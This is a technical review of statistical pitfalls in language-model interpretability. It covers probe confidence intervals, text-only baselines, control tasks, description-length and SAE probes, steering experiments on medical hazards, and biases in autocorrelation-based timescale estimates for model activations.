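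Cross-validation splits the data into several parts, called folds, and tests a probe on each fold after training it on the others. Tsatsos used eight folds, so any two probes shared six of their seven training folds. Their scores are therefore not independent, and an interval computed from the eight scores is too narrow by an unknown amount. Tsatsos labels these intervals "nominal" and relies more on agreement across four model families and on the separate OR-Bench test.

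### Test items that come in groups

Anglin also simulated texts nested within people, which resemble prompts nested within templates. The probability of classifying a text correctly varied between people, with a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Samples contained 5 to 50 people with about 30 texts each. An Agresti–Coull interval that treated the texts as independent contained the true accuracy only about 65% of the time.

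The size of the failure follows from the intraclass correlation ρ, the share of the variance that lies between people, which was about 0.11. With B texts per person, grouping multiplies the variance of the average by

design effect = 1 + ρ(B − 1)

or about 4.2 here, so the intervals were only half as wide as they should have been.

Dividing the number of texts by the design effect before applying the Agresti–Coull formula raised coverage to 93.0% with 20 people, and also correcting for the small number of people raised it to 94.7%. The Wald interval's coverage was still too low after adjustment.

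Coverage also depended on the type of bootstrap. A cluster bootstrap resamples only whole people, while a hierarchical bootstrap also resamples the texts within each person. With 20 people and about 30 texts each, the cluster intervals covered the true value 91.7% of the time and the hierarchical intervals 94.7%, even after Anglin added an artificial person with one text classified correctly and one incorrectly. With about three texts per person, the cluster intervals were accurate and the hierarchical intervals were wider than necessary.

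As with templates, adding groups narrows the interval more than adding texts to each group. For 400 texts, an accuracy of 90% and ρ = 0.1, the interval is ±4.3 points with 10 texts per person and ±9.3 points with 50. The simulations used one accuracy level and one main value of ρ, so researchers running a probing study would need to estimate ρ from their own templates or documents.

### Text-only baselines

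An interval shows how precisely a study measured a score. To judge whether the score is impressive, researchers compare it with a baseline. The simplest baseline is a classifier that uses the text instead of the activations, usually as word counts that give rare words more weight.

The activation probe's lead varies widely. The table gives results from Tsatsos for harmful requests, from *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and from *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) for sentiment.

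| Property | Text-only AUROC | Activation probe's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, XSTest | 0.73 | 0.15 to 0.20 |
| Harmful requests, OR-Bench | 0.64 | 0.03 to 0.20 |
| Sycophancy, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.84 to 0.88 | 0.03 to 0.08 |
| Sycophancy, Gemma-3-12B | 0.91 to 0.97 | 0.01 to 0.03 |
| Sentiment | 0.83 | about 0.14 |

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), word statistics did significantly worse than the activation probe. Kazei found that the benefit of using activations depended on the task. In Qwen3-1.7B, activations added 7.4 points of accuracy when separating refusals from wrong answers, but at most 3 points, which is within the noise, when predicting whether an answer would be correct. In Gemma 2 2B, they added 16.3 points on the refusal task.

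A probe's lead over a text classifier measures how much easier a property is to read from the activations than from the text, given a certain classifier and number of labels. It can't show that the activations contain more information, because the model computes them from the text and processing can't add information. A good enough text classifier could therefore match any probe. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, a word-count classifier for toxicity scored 0.836 with 500 labels and 0.904 with about 5,000. The comparison is still worth making if the probe and the text classifier get the same training data. It is most informative on prompts like those in XSTest, where individual words don't reveal the answer.

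### Control tasks

A flexible probe may score well by learning the task itself rather than by reading information the model already represents. Hewitt and Liang (2019) tested this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, using ELMo, an early language model. The real task was to label each word's part of speech. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag and used the same tag wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn such tags only by recognising words and memorising their labels. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

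A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, for a selectivity of 26.0. A neural network with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The network's 0.1-point advantage on the real task is therefore poor evidence that it extracted more information from ELMo. Reducing its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by 0.1 points.

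Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% versus 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 versus 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes words easier to identify, which helps a probe guess their part of speech.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) objects that high accuracy on a control task may not come from the probe alone, because the activations already contain the word identities that the task needs. Its own prompt-based probe scored 74% on random tags. That would make it the least selective probe in the paper, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) proposes keeping the real labels and simplifying the representation instead, for example by replacing each activation with a vector that depends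 only on the word. Researchers estimate the information lost in this simplification, called the gain, from the losses of two probes. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) shows that this estimate is accurate if both probes fall equally far short of a perfect fit, and biased otherwise.

Researchers still use control tasks, and they design them around the shortcut a probe is most likely to take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching in a state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Patching succeeds more often with states from early positions, so a probe could score well just by recognising the position. The control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat this control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC in one model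 and 0.263 in the other.

### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replaced accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. In their online version, the sender transmits the labels in blocks. The first block costs log₂ K bits per label for K classes. Both sides then train the same probe on the labels sent so far and use its predictions to encode the next block:

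codelength = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(next block | probe trained on earlier blocks)

where t₁ is the number of labels in the first block.

In a set of 1,000 labels with two classes, the first 100 take 100 bits to encode. If a probe trained on them gives each correct label in the next 400 a probability of 0.8, those 400 take 129 bits. If retraining raises this probability to 0.95, the last 500 take 37 bits, for a total of 266. With a probe that reached only 0.6 in the second block but the same 0.95 at the end, the total would be 432 bits. The two probes have the same final performance, but the first learned the property from less data.

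Voita and Titov repeated the part-of-speech experiment with a two-layer neural network. On ELMo's word embeddings, the probe was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%), but the random tags took 302 kilobits to transmit (their codelength) and the real ones 173. Ranking the two tasks by accuracy gave the wrong order in 8 of 10 probe settings, while ranking them by codelength never did. The accuracy ranking of the first and second layers also changed with the random seed, although the first layer's codelength was clearly shorter.

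Variational coding, the other version of the method, explicitly includes the probe's weights in the codelength. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes this term as a penalty for moving the weights away from a prior distribution. A codelength therefore depends on the prior or the block sizes, as well as on the probe and how it learns. Voita and Titov note that their two codes gave similar results, though they acknowledge earlier image experiments in which variational codes compressed poorly. Codelength is suited to comparing layers or tasks on the same data, but it is no better than accuracy at showing that a model uses a property.

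### Sparse autoencoder probes

Weak baselines can also make a new kind of probe look better than it is. SAE features are supposed to correspond to meaningful concepts, so a probe built on a few of them might need less data or be less affected by noise. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 113 datasets, with scarce data, unbalanced classes, noisy labels and shifted test sets.

One study of sparse autoencoder (SAE) probes chose the best probing method for each dataset on validation data, then scored it on test data, both with and without SAE probes among the options. Choosing on validation data avoids crediting SAEs with lucky test scores. Adding SAE probes slightly lowered performance under standard conditions and did not improve it on average when data were scarce or classes were unbalanced. In direct comparisons, ordinary logistic regression did better on average than SAE probes with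 noisy labels and shifted test sets.

SAE probes that used only the last token beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. When the SAE probes could use every token but the baselines still used only the last, the figure rose to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% once the baselines could also use every token. The researchers caution that probing is only one test of whether SAEs are useful.

### High scores, few corrected errors

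In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen 2.5 7B on 400 medical cases, 144 of which physicians had judged hazardous. A linear probe separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982 (95% interval 0.968 to 0.993), but the model's written answers flagged only 65 of the 144 hazards (45%).

They then tried to correct the missed hazards by changing activations. They also tested Steerling-8B, a model that routes its computation through named medical concepts.

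| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling: hazard concepts | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling: random concepts | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen: SAE features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen: correction direction, layer 22 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen: correction direction, layer 23 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

The last two rows come from nearly the same intervention, a strong push from the average missed hazard towards the average detected one. Basu and colleagues computed these directions from the same cases they tried to correct, so even these modest gains may be overstated. They did not finish a control using random directions at the strength in the last row. At half that strength, a random push corrected 3 cases and lost 9.

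The reported 53-point gap between knowledge and action is the probe's AUROC (98.2%) minus the model's detection rate (45%), which are different measures. The probe's accuracy was 96% and the model's was 70%, a gap of 26 points. Part of that gap comes from the keyword search used to grade the answers, which missed advice such as "contact the patient's healthcare provider". A refined search raised the model's detection rate to 73%.

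The probe's score may also overstate how well the model represents hazards. Physicians wrote half of the cases, and 66% of those were hazards, compared with only 6% of the other half, which were real patient messages. A classifier given only each case's source would have an AUROC of about 0.83. The probe also scored 0.964 at layer 0, before most of the model's processing, so much of the signal may lie in the wording. Testing a text-only classifier within each source would help to settle this.

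The failed interventions may have been too crude, so they don't prove that the model ignores the information. The SAE, for instance, was trained on only 400 cases. Basu and colleagues suggest using a probe as a separate monitor that flags likely errors for a person to review. This would only require the probe to predict well on new cases.

Successful steering can be equally hard to interpret. Kazei found three directions for refusal in Qwen3-1.7B, using a probe, an SAE feature and direct optimisation. The directions were 50° to 81° apart. Steering along any of them made the model begin most of its wrong answers like refusals, but only about a third became actual refusals. Forcing the model to start with the same opening words, without editing its activations, produced actual refusals at the same rate.

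## Bias in autocorrelation and timescale estimates

A timescale measures how long a signal, such as one neuron's activation, stays correlated with its own past as the network processes a text. Neuroscientists developed the standard methods for estimating timescales from brain recordings, and researchers have begun to apply them to language models. These methods systematically underestimate timescales, and the bias can be large when the time series is short.

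### Reading a timescale from a curve

Let x₁ to x_T be a neuron's activations on T successive tokens, with true mean μ and variance σ². The autocorrelation at lag k is the correlation between values k tokens apart:

ρ(k) = E[(x_t − μ)(x_{t+k} − μ)] / σ²

The numerator is called the autocovariance. In the simplest model, a first-order autoregressive or AR(1) process, each value's deviation from the mean is φ times the previous deviation plus fresh noise. The autocorrelation then decays exponentially, with ρ(k) = φᵏ = e^(−k/τ), and the timescale is τ = −1/ln φ. A timescale of 100 tokens corresponds to φ = 0.990, and a timescale of 17 tokens to φ = 0.943.

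*Neural timescales from a computational perspective* (Zeraati, Levina and colleagues, 2024) reviews ways to get τ from an estimated autocorrelation curve. One is to fit an exponential. Another is to find the lag at which the curve falls to a threshold, usually 1/e (about 0.37) or 0.5. A third is to compute the integrated autocorrelation, which is the area under the positive part of the curve. The brain-imaging study *Atypical intrinsic neural timescale in autism* computes this area by summing the values until the curve first reaches zero.

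If the autocorrelation curve is a perfect exponential, the fit, the 1/e crossing and the area under the curve all give τ. For other curves, they estimate different quantities. If half of a signal's variance has a timescale of 10 and the other half has a timescale of 100, the area is 55 but the curve crosses 1/e at lag 35, however much data the researcher has.

### What subtracting the mean does

Researchers don't know the true mean, μ, so they subtract the average of the series, x̄. If a slow fluctuation keeps the signal high for much of the series, x̄ is high too, and subtracting it removes part of the fluctuation they want to measure.

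The size of this effect follows from a short calculation. Write m for the error in the mean, x̄ − μ. Each product (x_t − x̄)(x_{t+k} − x̄) equals (x_t − μ − m)(x_{t+k} − μ − m). Averaged over the series, the two cross terms contribute about −2m² and the last term +m², for a total of −m². The average of m² over repeated samples is the variance of x̄, so

expected autocovariance at lag k ≈ σ²ρ(k) − Var(x̄)

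Subtracting the sample mean lowers the estimated autocovariance by about Var(x̄) at every lag, including lag 0. If the values were independent, Var(x̄) would be σ²/T. For an AR(1) process it is larger by a factor of about (1 + φ)/(1 − φ), which is close to 2τ when τ is more than a few tokens. The share of the variance lost is therefore v ≈ 2τ/T, and the estimated autocorrelation is roughly [ρ(k) − v]/(1 − v).

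For a series of 1,024 tokens with a true timescale of 100, v is 0.195, and the estimated curve reaches 1/e at lag 71, where the true autocorrelation is still 0.195 + 0.805 × 0.368, or 0.491. *T-statistic for Autoregressive process* (2018) derives the exact variance of the mean, which gives a v of 0.176 and a crossing at lag 74. With a true timescale of 17, v is only 0.033 and the crossing is at lag 16. The estimate is more than a quarter too low for the longer timescale and about 6% too low for the shorter one, so a true ratio of 5.9 between them shrinks to about 4.5.

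The table applies the exact variance to the other ways of reading the curve, leaving out all other errors.

| Method, with T = 1,024 | True timescale 100 | True timescale 17 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/e crossing | 74 | 16 |
| Exponential fit to 100 lags | 75 | 15 |
| Exponential fit to 300 lags | 63 | 15 |
| Area up to the first zero | 63 | 15 |

Fitting more lags makes the long timescale worse, because the fit then includes more of the tail. The true curve never reaches zero, but the estimated one falls below it at about lag 174. Integrating over all lags would be useless. If every autocovariance is divided by T, the estimated autocorrelations at lags 1 to T − 1 add up to exactly −½ for any series whatsoever. (Deviations from x̄ sum to zero, and the square of that sum contains each lag-0 product once and every other product twice.)

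The bias also makes timescale estimates from series of different lengths incomparable. By the same calculation, the estimated autocorrelation of the process with a timescale of 100 would cross 1/e at about lag 57 in series of 512 tokens and lag 97 in series of 10,240. A researcher who compared a model's timescales on short and long documents could find a difference caused entirely by document length. Averaging the curves from thousands of short documents would not help, since each curve has the same expected bias.

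### The classical formulas

Dividing one estimate by another adds a second bias. As with normalised patching effects, the mean of a ratio differs from the ratio of the means. *Bias corrected minimum distance estimator for short and long memory processes* (2018) derives the exact bias of the autocovariances but describes the calculation for autocorrelations as far more complicated, because the numerator and denominator vary together. For an AR(1) process with normally distributed noise, this part of the bias is about −2kφᵏ/T. Together, the two parts give the expected value of the estimated autocorrelation r(k) to first order in 1/T:

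E[r(k)] ≈ φᵏ − (1/T) · [ (1 + φ)/(1 − φ) · (1 − φᵏ) + 2kφᵏ ]

Kendall and, separately, Marriott and Pope published first-order results of this kind in 1954. At lag 1 the bias reduces to −(1 + 3φ)/T, the expression that *Model-based bias correction for short AR(1) and AR(2) processes* (2020) gives for maximum-likelihood estimates of φ. *A comparative simulation study of AR(1) estimators in short time series* (Krone, Albers and Timmerman, 2015) gives −(1 + 4φ)/T for the ordinary lag-1 autocorrelation. The two formulas are consistent because the ordinary estimator divides a sum of T − 1 products by a sum of T squares, which lowers the result by another φ/T.

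With the second bias included, the average curve for a timescale of 100 crosses 1/e at about lag 64 instead of 71 to 74. This figure is rough because first-order formulas become less accurate when the series is only ten timescales long. They can still work well in extreme cases, such as six observations with φ = 0.9, where the formula gives a bias of −0.77 and simulations cited by Krone and colleagues found −0.73.

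Fitting an AR(1) model directly to the series, by least squares or maximum likelihood, removes the need to choose lags, but the estimate is still biased. With φ = 0.9900 and 1,024 tokens, the average estimate is about 0.9862, which corresponds to a timescale of 72. Krone and colleagues compared several AR(1) estimators on series of 10 to 100 observations. A Bayesian method whose prior favours strong autocorrelation had the least bias, while the ordinary lag-1 autocorrelation varied least from sample to sample. When the simulated data had a second kind of dependence that the fitted model lacked, the bias grew with the strength of that dependence.

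All these formulas assume that correlations die out quickly. In a long-memory process they decay as a power of the lag, so the process has no single timescale, and the bias shrinks more slowly as the series gets longer. *Bias Correction of Persistence Measures in Fractionally Integrated Models* (2013) gives the rate as T^(2d−1), where d measures the strength of the memory. With d = 0.3, a series ten times as long has 40% of the original bias, compared with 10% for an AR(1) process. *Bias corrected minimum distance estimator for short and long memory processes* reports that the estimated autocovariances of a long-memory process decay fast on average, much like those of a short-memory process, so a short series can yield a modest timescale estimate even though the process has no single timescale.

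### Correcting the bias

The simplest correction adds the estimated bias back. An estimate of 0.9862 becomes 0.9862 + (1 + 3 × 0.9862)/1024, or about 0.990, which gives the right timescale. But the correction turns an estimate of 0.997 into 1.0009, for which no timescale exists. *Model-based bias correction for short AR(1) and AR(2) processes* warns that a linear correction is not accurate enough for very short series.

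If a researcher has many series, a better option is to estimate one mean from all of them. *MR. Estimator, a toolbox to determine intrinsic timescales from subsampled spiking activity* (Spitzner, Dehning and colleagues, 2020) describes software that includes this option and was designed for recordings split into trials. With 100 independent series of 1,024 tokens, the pooled mean has a hundredth of the variance of a single series' mean, and the 1/e crossing for a timescale of 100 returns to almost exactly 100. In the paper's simulations, which used 50 trials each, estimates were precise even when each trial was only about ten times as long as the timescale.

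Pooling assumes that every series has the same true mean. If 10% of a neuron's variance comes from differences in mean between documents, the pooled curve levels off at 0.1 instead of zero, which biases the estimate upward. With a true timescale of 100, the curve crosses 1/e at about lag 121. Spitzner and colleagues therefore also offer a version that subtracts each trial's own mean, and they recommend comparing the two. They advise using trials at least ten times as long as the expected timescale, but that rule is too lenient when each trial's own mean is subtracted. The example of a timescale of 100 in 1,024 tokens satisfies the rule, but the estimate is still a quarter too low.

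Their software can also fit an exponential with a free height and a constant offset. Subtracting the mean lowers the whole autocovariance curve by a constant, so in principle this fit recovers the right decay despite the bias. But a short, noisy series may not contain enough information to distinguish a small offset from a slow decay, and the offset can also absorb a real slow component.

Another approach leaves the bias in place and reproduces it in simulated data. The abcTau package, one of the tools in Zeraati and colleagues' review, works in these steps:

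1. Choose a model that can generate data with known timescales, such as a sum of continuous-time AR(1) processes, and draw candidate timescales from a broad range.
2. Simulate series with the same length, number, mean and variance as the real ones.
3. Compute the autocorrelation of both sets in the same way, and keep the candidates whose simulated curve is close to the real one.
4. Draw new candidates near those that survived, tighten the criterion and repeat.

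The simulated curves have about the same bias as the real one, so the surviving timescales do not need correcting. Their spread measures the remaining uncertainty.

Tests on three synthetic processes compared this method with direct fits. The first process had a timescale of 20 milliseconds, the second had one of 60 milliseconds plus a regular oscillation, and the third produced neural spikes with timescales of 5 and 80 milliseconds. Across 500 simulated datasets, direct fits to one-second trials missed the true values for all three processes, even though they used the correct formula for the curve. In one example of each process, the simulation-based method's best estimates were 20.2 milliseconds for the first, 60.5 for the second, and 4.7 and 80 for the third. On recordings from a monkey's visual cortex, it estimated timescales of 8 and 70 milliseconds, while a direct fit gave 5 and 57.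 The true values are unknown, but data simulated with the longer timescales matched the recorded autocorrelation better.

The method takes far more computation than fitting a curve, and its estimate depends on choosing a suitable generating model. A direct fit is good enough when the series is long compared with the timescale. With 100 timescales of data, v is about 0.02 and the 1/e crossing is only about 3% too early. Researchers can check a given case by simulating data with the timescale they fitted, fitting the simulated data, and comparing the two estimates. The check is less reliable as a correction, because the bias depends on the true timescale and the simulation uses an estimate that is already too short.

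*iSTTC* (Pochinok, Hanganu-Opatz and Chini, 2026) replaces the autocorrelation for signals made of separate events, such as a neuron's spikes. The method shifts a copy of the spike train by each lag and counts how many spikes in one train are close to a spike in the other, correcting for how much of the recording lies near a spike. On 100,000 simulated ten-minute recordings, the resulting timescales had errors about 8% smaller on average than those from the ordinary autocorrelation. The improvement was largest for neurons that fired rarely or in bursts. The method took about 0.28 seconds per neuron, compared with 0.009 seconds for the ordinary autocorrelation.

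These recordings were at least 2,000 times as long as the timescales, so the comparison provides little evidence about the bias from subtracting a mean. Pochinok and colleagues also simulated short trials, where their method outperformed the usual one, especially when there were few trials. Their method might suit SAE features, which are inactive on most tokens, but it would ignore how strongly a feature fires.

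### Standard errors

For an AR(1) process, the standard error of the estimated φ is about √((1 − φ²)/T). The timescale is a steep function of φ when φ is close to 1, and multiplying by the slope of that function gives

SE(τ) ≈ τ · √(2τ/T)

The relative standard error is thus the square root of the quantity that the bias depends on. With 1,024 tokens, it is 44% for a timescale of 100 tokens and 18% for a timescale of 17. Averaging over 100 independent series reduces the standard error for the 100-token timescale to about 4 tokens, but the bias in the 1/e crossing stays at around −26 tokens. Bootstrapping whole series does not reveal the bias, because every resample is biased too. Spitzner and colleagues recommend around 100 trials for the bootstrap, and their software reports 75% intervals by default, which are much narrower than the usual 95% intervals.

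A symmetric interval is also misleading for a single series. The interval 100 ± 1.96 × 44 runs from about 13 to 187 tokens. Computing the interval for φ first and then converting its ends gives 53 to about 750. The second interval makes it clearer that the data can rule out short timescales but not very long ones.

Real signals are rarely exact AR(1) processes, so these formulas need a more general replacement. Riegner, Davenport and colleagues (2026) developed one for brain imaging in *Estimating fMRI timescale maps*. They say most studies in that field report timescales without standard errors. They define two estimands. The time-domain timescale comes from regressing each value on the previous one, and the autocorrelation-domain timescale comes from fitting φᵏ to the first K autocorrelations. The two are equal for an AR(1) process and generally differ otherwise.

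For both, they use Newey–West standard errors, which allow for dependence between successive errors by adding up their covariances over a limited number of lags, called the bandwidth. In simulations with 10,000 series per setting, the ordinary standard errors were too small when the process was not AR(1), and the Newey–West version removed most of the shortfall. The time-domain method was usually the more precise of the two and was much faster.

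Riegner and colleagues describe their estimators as largely unbiased, but their series had 4,800 time points and timescales of at most about 4.5, so each series was more than 1,000 times as long as its timescale. The first-order formula predicts a bias of only about half a percent for such series. Their result does not apply to a timescale of 100 in 1,024 tokens.

They also show that noise changes the quantity being estimated. Adding independent noise to a signal raises its variance but not its covariances between different time points, so every autocorrelation except the one at lag 0 shrinks by the same factor. For a signal with a timescale of 4.48 and the largest amount of noise they tested, the time-domain timescale is 1.3 and the autocorrelation-domain timescale is 2.4. A valid confidence interval would then be an interval for 1.3 or 2.4 rather than 4.48. Fitting the exponential with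 a free height, as Spitzner and colleagues do because electrodes record only a small part of the brain, would recover 4.48. A network's activations have no measurement noise, but a neuron that mixes a slow signal with unrelated responses to individual tokens has the same problem.

*Residual Curvature and Wald Calibration in Autocorrelation-Based Timescale Estimation* (Sim, November 2026) found an error in the published standard error formula for the autocorrelation domain. The fit chooses the φ with the smallest squared misfit, and the precision of that choice depends on how sharply the misfit curves upward around its minimum. This curvature comes partly from the slope of the fitted exponential and partly from the mismatch between the exponential and the true autocorrelations. The published formula omits the part due to the mismatch.

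One of Sim's examples uses only two lags. The true autocorrelations are 3/7 and 9/28, and the best-fitting φ is ½, which predicts ½ and ¼. The true values are 1/14 below the prediction at lag 1 and 1/14 above it at lag 2. The published formula gives a curvature of 2, but the full value is 2 − 2 × 1/14, or 13/7. The standard error should therefore be 2 ÷ (13/7) = 14/13 times the published one, or about 8% larger.

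The discrepancy can be much larger, and in either direction. Sim calculated the ratio of the correct standard error to the published one for processes that Riegner and colleagues had simulated, and found ratios from 0.38 to 1.37. Signals with added noise had ratios above 1, which means the published intervals are too narrow. At the noisiest setting, a nominal 95% interval would contain its estimand only 85% of the time in large samples. Signals with oscillations had ratios below 1, so their intervals are too wide. The ratio is 1 when the process is exactly AR(1). Riegner and colleagues originally simulated these processes for the time-domain standard error, which does not have this problem.

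Correcting the curvature does not make the intervals fully reliable. In Sim's main simulation, a noisy signal with 3,600 time points, the correction raised the coverage of 95% intervals for φ from 77.8% to 90.5%. Much of the remaining shortfall came from using a bandwidth of only 5 lags, and increasing it to 64 raised coverage to 93.6%. For an exact AR(1) process with 1,000 time points, which needed no correction, estimating the extra term added noise and lowered coverage from 93.8% to 92.3%.

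## Timescales reported for language models

Researchers have used "timescale" for at least four different quantities in language models: how quickly the effect of a changed context on a unit fades, how long a projection of the residual stream stays correlated with itself, how many consecutive tokens a feature stays active for, and a decay rate learned in training a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Published values for Gemma-2-2B range from under two tokens to nearly five hundred.

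### Recovery from a changed context

Chien, Zhang and Honey (2020), in *Mapping the Timescale Organization of Neural Language Models*, adapted a method from brain research to LSTMs, the recurrent networks that dominated language modelling before transformers. They took 77 long sentences from *Anna Karenina*, each made of two parts joined by ", and". They replaced the first part with random passages from the novel, kept the second part, and measured how far each unit's activation differed from its original value. A unit's timescale is the number of shared words it takes for this difference to fall by half. Of 635 units in the top layer, about 70% had timescales under 3 words and about 13% over 7.

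The timescales were fairly stable, correlating at 0.82 with those from Wikipedia sentences and at 0.83 with those from a different splitting point. But when the earlier passage ended in a full stop, most units hardly depended on that passage, so a timescale measured in words also depends on punctuation.

Unlike an autocorrelation, this design is an intervention. If a chapter mentions horses in every sentence, a unit that responds to horses can have a long autocorrelation even if its response to each mention fades within two words. The method also doesn't subtract a mean, so it avoids the bias described in the previous section. Its result can still depend on the window, because the calculation uses only the first 25 shared words. Suppose a unit's difference halves every 35 words. The difference reaches the midpoint between its first and last values in the window after 11 words. The formula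 as printed instead gives the point where the difference equals half of the total drop, which comes after 84 words. The two definitions agree for units that recover fully within the window, but some units still differed strongly after 20 words.

### Slow directions in Gemma-2-2B

In an exploratory experiment from 2026, a researcher looked for slow signals in the residual stream at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, using 5,000 web documents of 1,024 tokens each. A direction combines the stream's 2,304 coordinates into one number per token. For each direction, the researcher subtracted each document's mean from these numbers, computed their autocorrelation within the document, and averaged the autocorrelation curves over documents. The timescale was the first lag at which the average curve fell below a fixed threshold.

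At least 90% of 512 random directions had a timescale of one token, as did at least 90% of the 256 leading principal components (the directions of greatest variance). Another 256 directions, fitted so that their values would predict themselves at later tokens, had a 90th percentile of 17. About 31 directions accounted for roughly 80% of the total excess over random directions. Random mixtures of these 31 had a median timescale of 25 tokens, against 1.5 for mixtures of the first 31 principal components. Mixing only the slowest few gave much larger values:

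| Slowest directions in the mixture | Median timescale, tokens |
|---|---|
| 1 | 492 |
| 2 | 298 |
| 3 | 201 |
| 5 | 116 |
| 8 | 87 |
| 13 | 30 |
| 31 | 25 |

The controls are better than in much interpretability work. The researcher fitted the directions on 4,000 documents and measured them on two held-out sets of 500, with nearly identical results. The researcher had looked at one of these sets before fixing the analysis, and so labels its results exploratory. Directions fitted to a separate group of documents had a 90th percentile of 19 to 20, close to the original 17. Shuffling the token order reduced the original figure from 17 to 1. All 512 sampled mixtures of the slow directions exceeded the 95th percentile of random directions. These checks make it unlikely that the results come from overfitting or from an estimator that finds persistence everywhere.

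None of these controls can reveal a bias common to all the documents. Every document had the same length and went through the same estimator, so timescales were shortened in the same way in every split. With a threshold of 1/e, an exponential with a true timescale of 300 tokens would be measured as roughly 115 to 130 tokens in the training documents and in both held-out sets. The random directions can't reveal the bias either, because it grows with the timescale and theirs is close to one token. The bias is modest for the middle of the table, where a measured timescale of 25 tokens would correspond to a true timescale of about 29.

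### Could exponential decay give 492 tokens?

The largest reported timescale is nearly half the length of a document. The calculation below, which is separate from the experiment, shows what the longest possible exponential would look like after the subtraction.

As the timescale of an AR(1) process grows without limit, the series within one document behaves like a random walk. Once the document mean is gone, its expected autocovariance at lag k is proportional to

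(1 − u)(1 − 4u + 2u²), where u = k/T

For 1,024 tokens, this reaches zero at lag 300. No positive threshold can give a later crossing, and shorter timescales give earlier ones. Mixtures of exponentials, which include many power-law decays, cannot give a later crossing either.

Some software subtracts separate means from the two overlapping stretches of the series at each lag, as an ordinary correlation function does. The random walk's curve is then [(1 − 2u)/(1 − u)]³, which reaches zero at lag 512 and is already down to 0.0004 at lag 492. The latest possible crossing for an exponential depends on both the centring and the threshold:

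| Threshold | One mean per document | Separate means at each lag |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 118–153 | 175 |
| 1/e | 157–191 | 226 |
| 0.1 | 253–269 | 357 |

The ranges cover normalising by the variance of either the whole document or the overlapping stretches. These figures come from averaging the covariances before dividing. The experiment instead averaged each document's own ratio, which probably gives lower values. So 492 is not a plausible result for exponential decay at any usual threshold, and the 298 for two directions exceeds all but one of the ceilings in the table.

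Drift with position is a likelier cause. Suppose a direction's value rises steadily from the start of a document to the end. With separate means at each lag, a straight line has a correlation of 1 with itself at every lag. If the line makes up 68% of the variance and independent noise makes up the rest, the correlation would cross 1/e at lag 492. But with one mean per document, a straight line's correlation with itself reaches zero at lag 375, so simple drift would not explain the reading either. The explanation would then have to be more unusual, such as a threshold near zero and values that swing in opposite directions at the two ends of a document.

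Shuffling recorded activations destroys both drift and memory, so the shuffling control can't show which one produced the timescale of 492. The reported fall from 17 to 1 is also for the 90th percentile, not the slowest direction. A more direct check would average the projection over documents at each token position, subtract that average and measure the timescale again. If the 492 came from a drift common to all documents, most of it would disappear.

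### Document means and corpus means

Subtracting each document's mean also changes what counts as persistence. If activations along a direction are high throughout every contract and low throughout every recipe, the subtraction removes that difference, so the measure misses information that lasts the whole document. Subtracting a single mean for the corpus keeps that information.

Suppose 30% of a direction's variance lies between documents, and the rest lies within them, with an autocorrelation that decays exponentially over a timescale of 10 tokens. With corpus centring, the overall autocorrelation at lag k is 0.3 + 0.7e^(−k/10), which crosses 1/e at about lag 23. With document centring, it crosses at about lag 10. If the share between documents were 40%, the corpus-centred curve would never cross 1/e.

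The researcher concluded that the slow directions mostly track lasting properties of web pages, such as register, subject area and formatting. However, the estimator can detect such a property only if it changes partway through a page, as when an article is followed by legal boilerplate, which complicates this interpretation.

Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, measured autocorrelation in five models with both kinds of centring. They used a layer's whole activation vector instead of single directions. Their autocorrelation is the average dot product between the vector at a text's last token and the vector k tokens earlier, scaled to equal 1 at lag 0. At each position they first subtracted the average over 500 texts. This removes any drift common to all the texts but keeps each text's own constant, almost the reverse of what the Gemma-2-2B experiment did.

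Deeper layers had larger autocorrelations at any given lag, and the deepest had a flat tail across the whole context. The flat tail disappeared when Cagnetta and Acevedo also subtracted each text's own mean. Before that subtraction, the autocorrelation summed over lags increased with depth almost to the last layer, but afterwards it levelled off about halfway through the network. Whether late layers hold information longer than middle ones therefore depends on the centring. Cagnetta and Acevedo don't treat the text mean as an artefact, since it may encode information relevant to the whole text.

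The levelling off may be partly bias. Shuffling the token positions pushed the average product between two positions below zero by only 1/(T − 1) of the variance around the text mean, or 0.005 for a text of 200 tokens, because shuffling removes the signal's memory. With the tokens in their real order, subtracting the text mean removes roughly 2τ/T of the variance, so layers with slower signals lose more. The summed version, like the area under a whole autocorrelation curve, comes to zero for any signal when taken over all lags, including lag 0. It is therefore informative about a layer only if the sum stops early, and its value depends on where it stops.

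A flat tail can appear without training. In a small transformer with random weights, Cagnetta and Acevedo found autocorrelations that were the same at every lag, rising from 0.013 in the first layer to 0.066 in the fourth. Untrained attention averages over the context almost evenly, so different positions receive much of the same input. Training removed this component. A network with random weights is therefore a useful null model for timescales, alongside random directions in a trained network.

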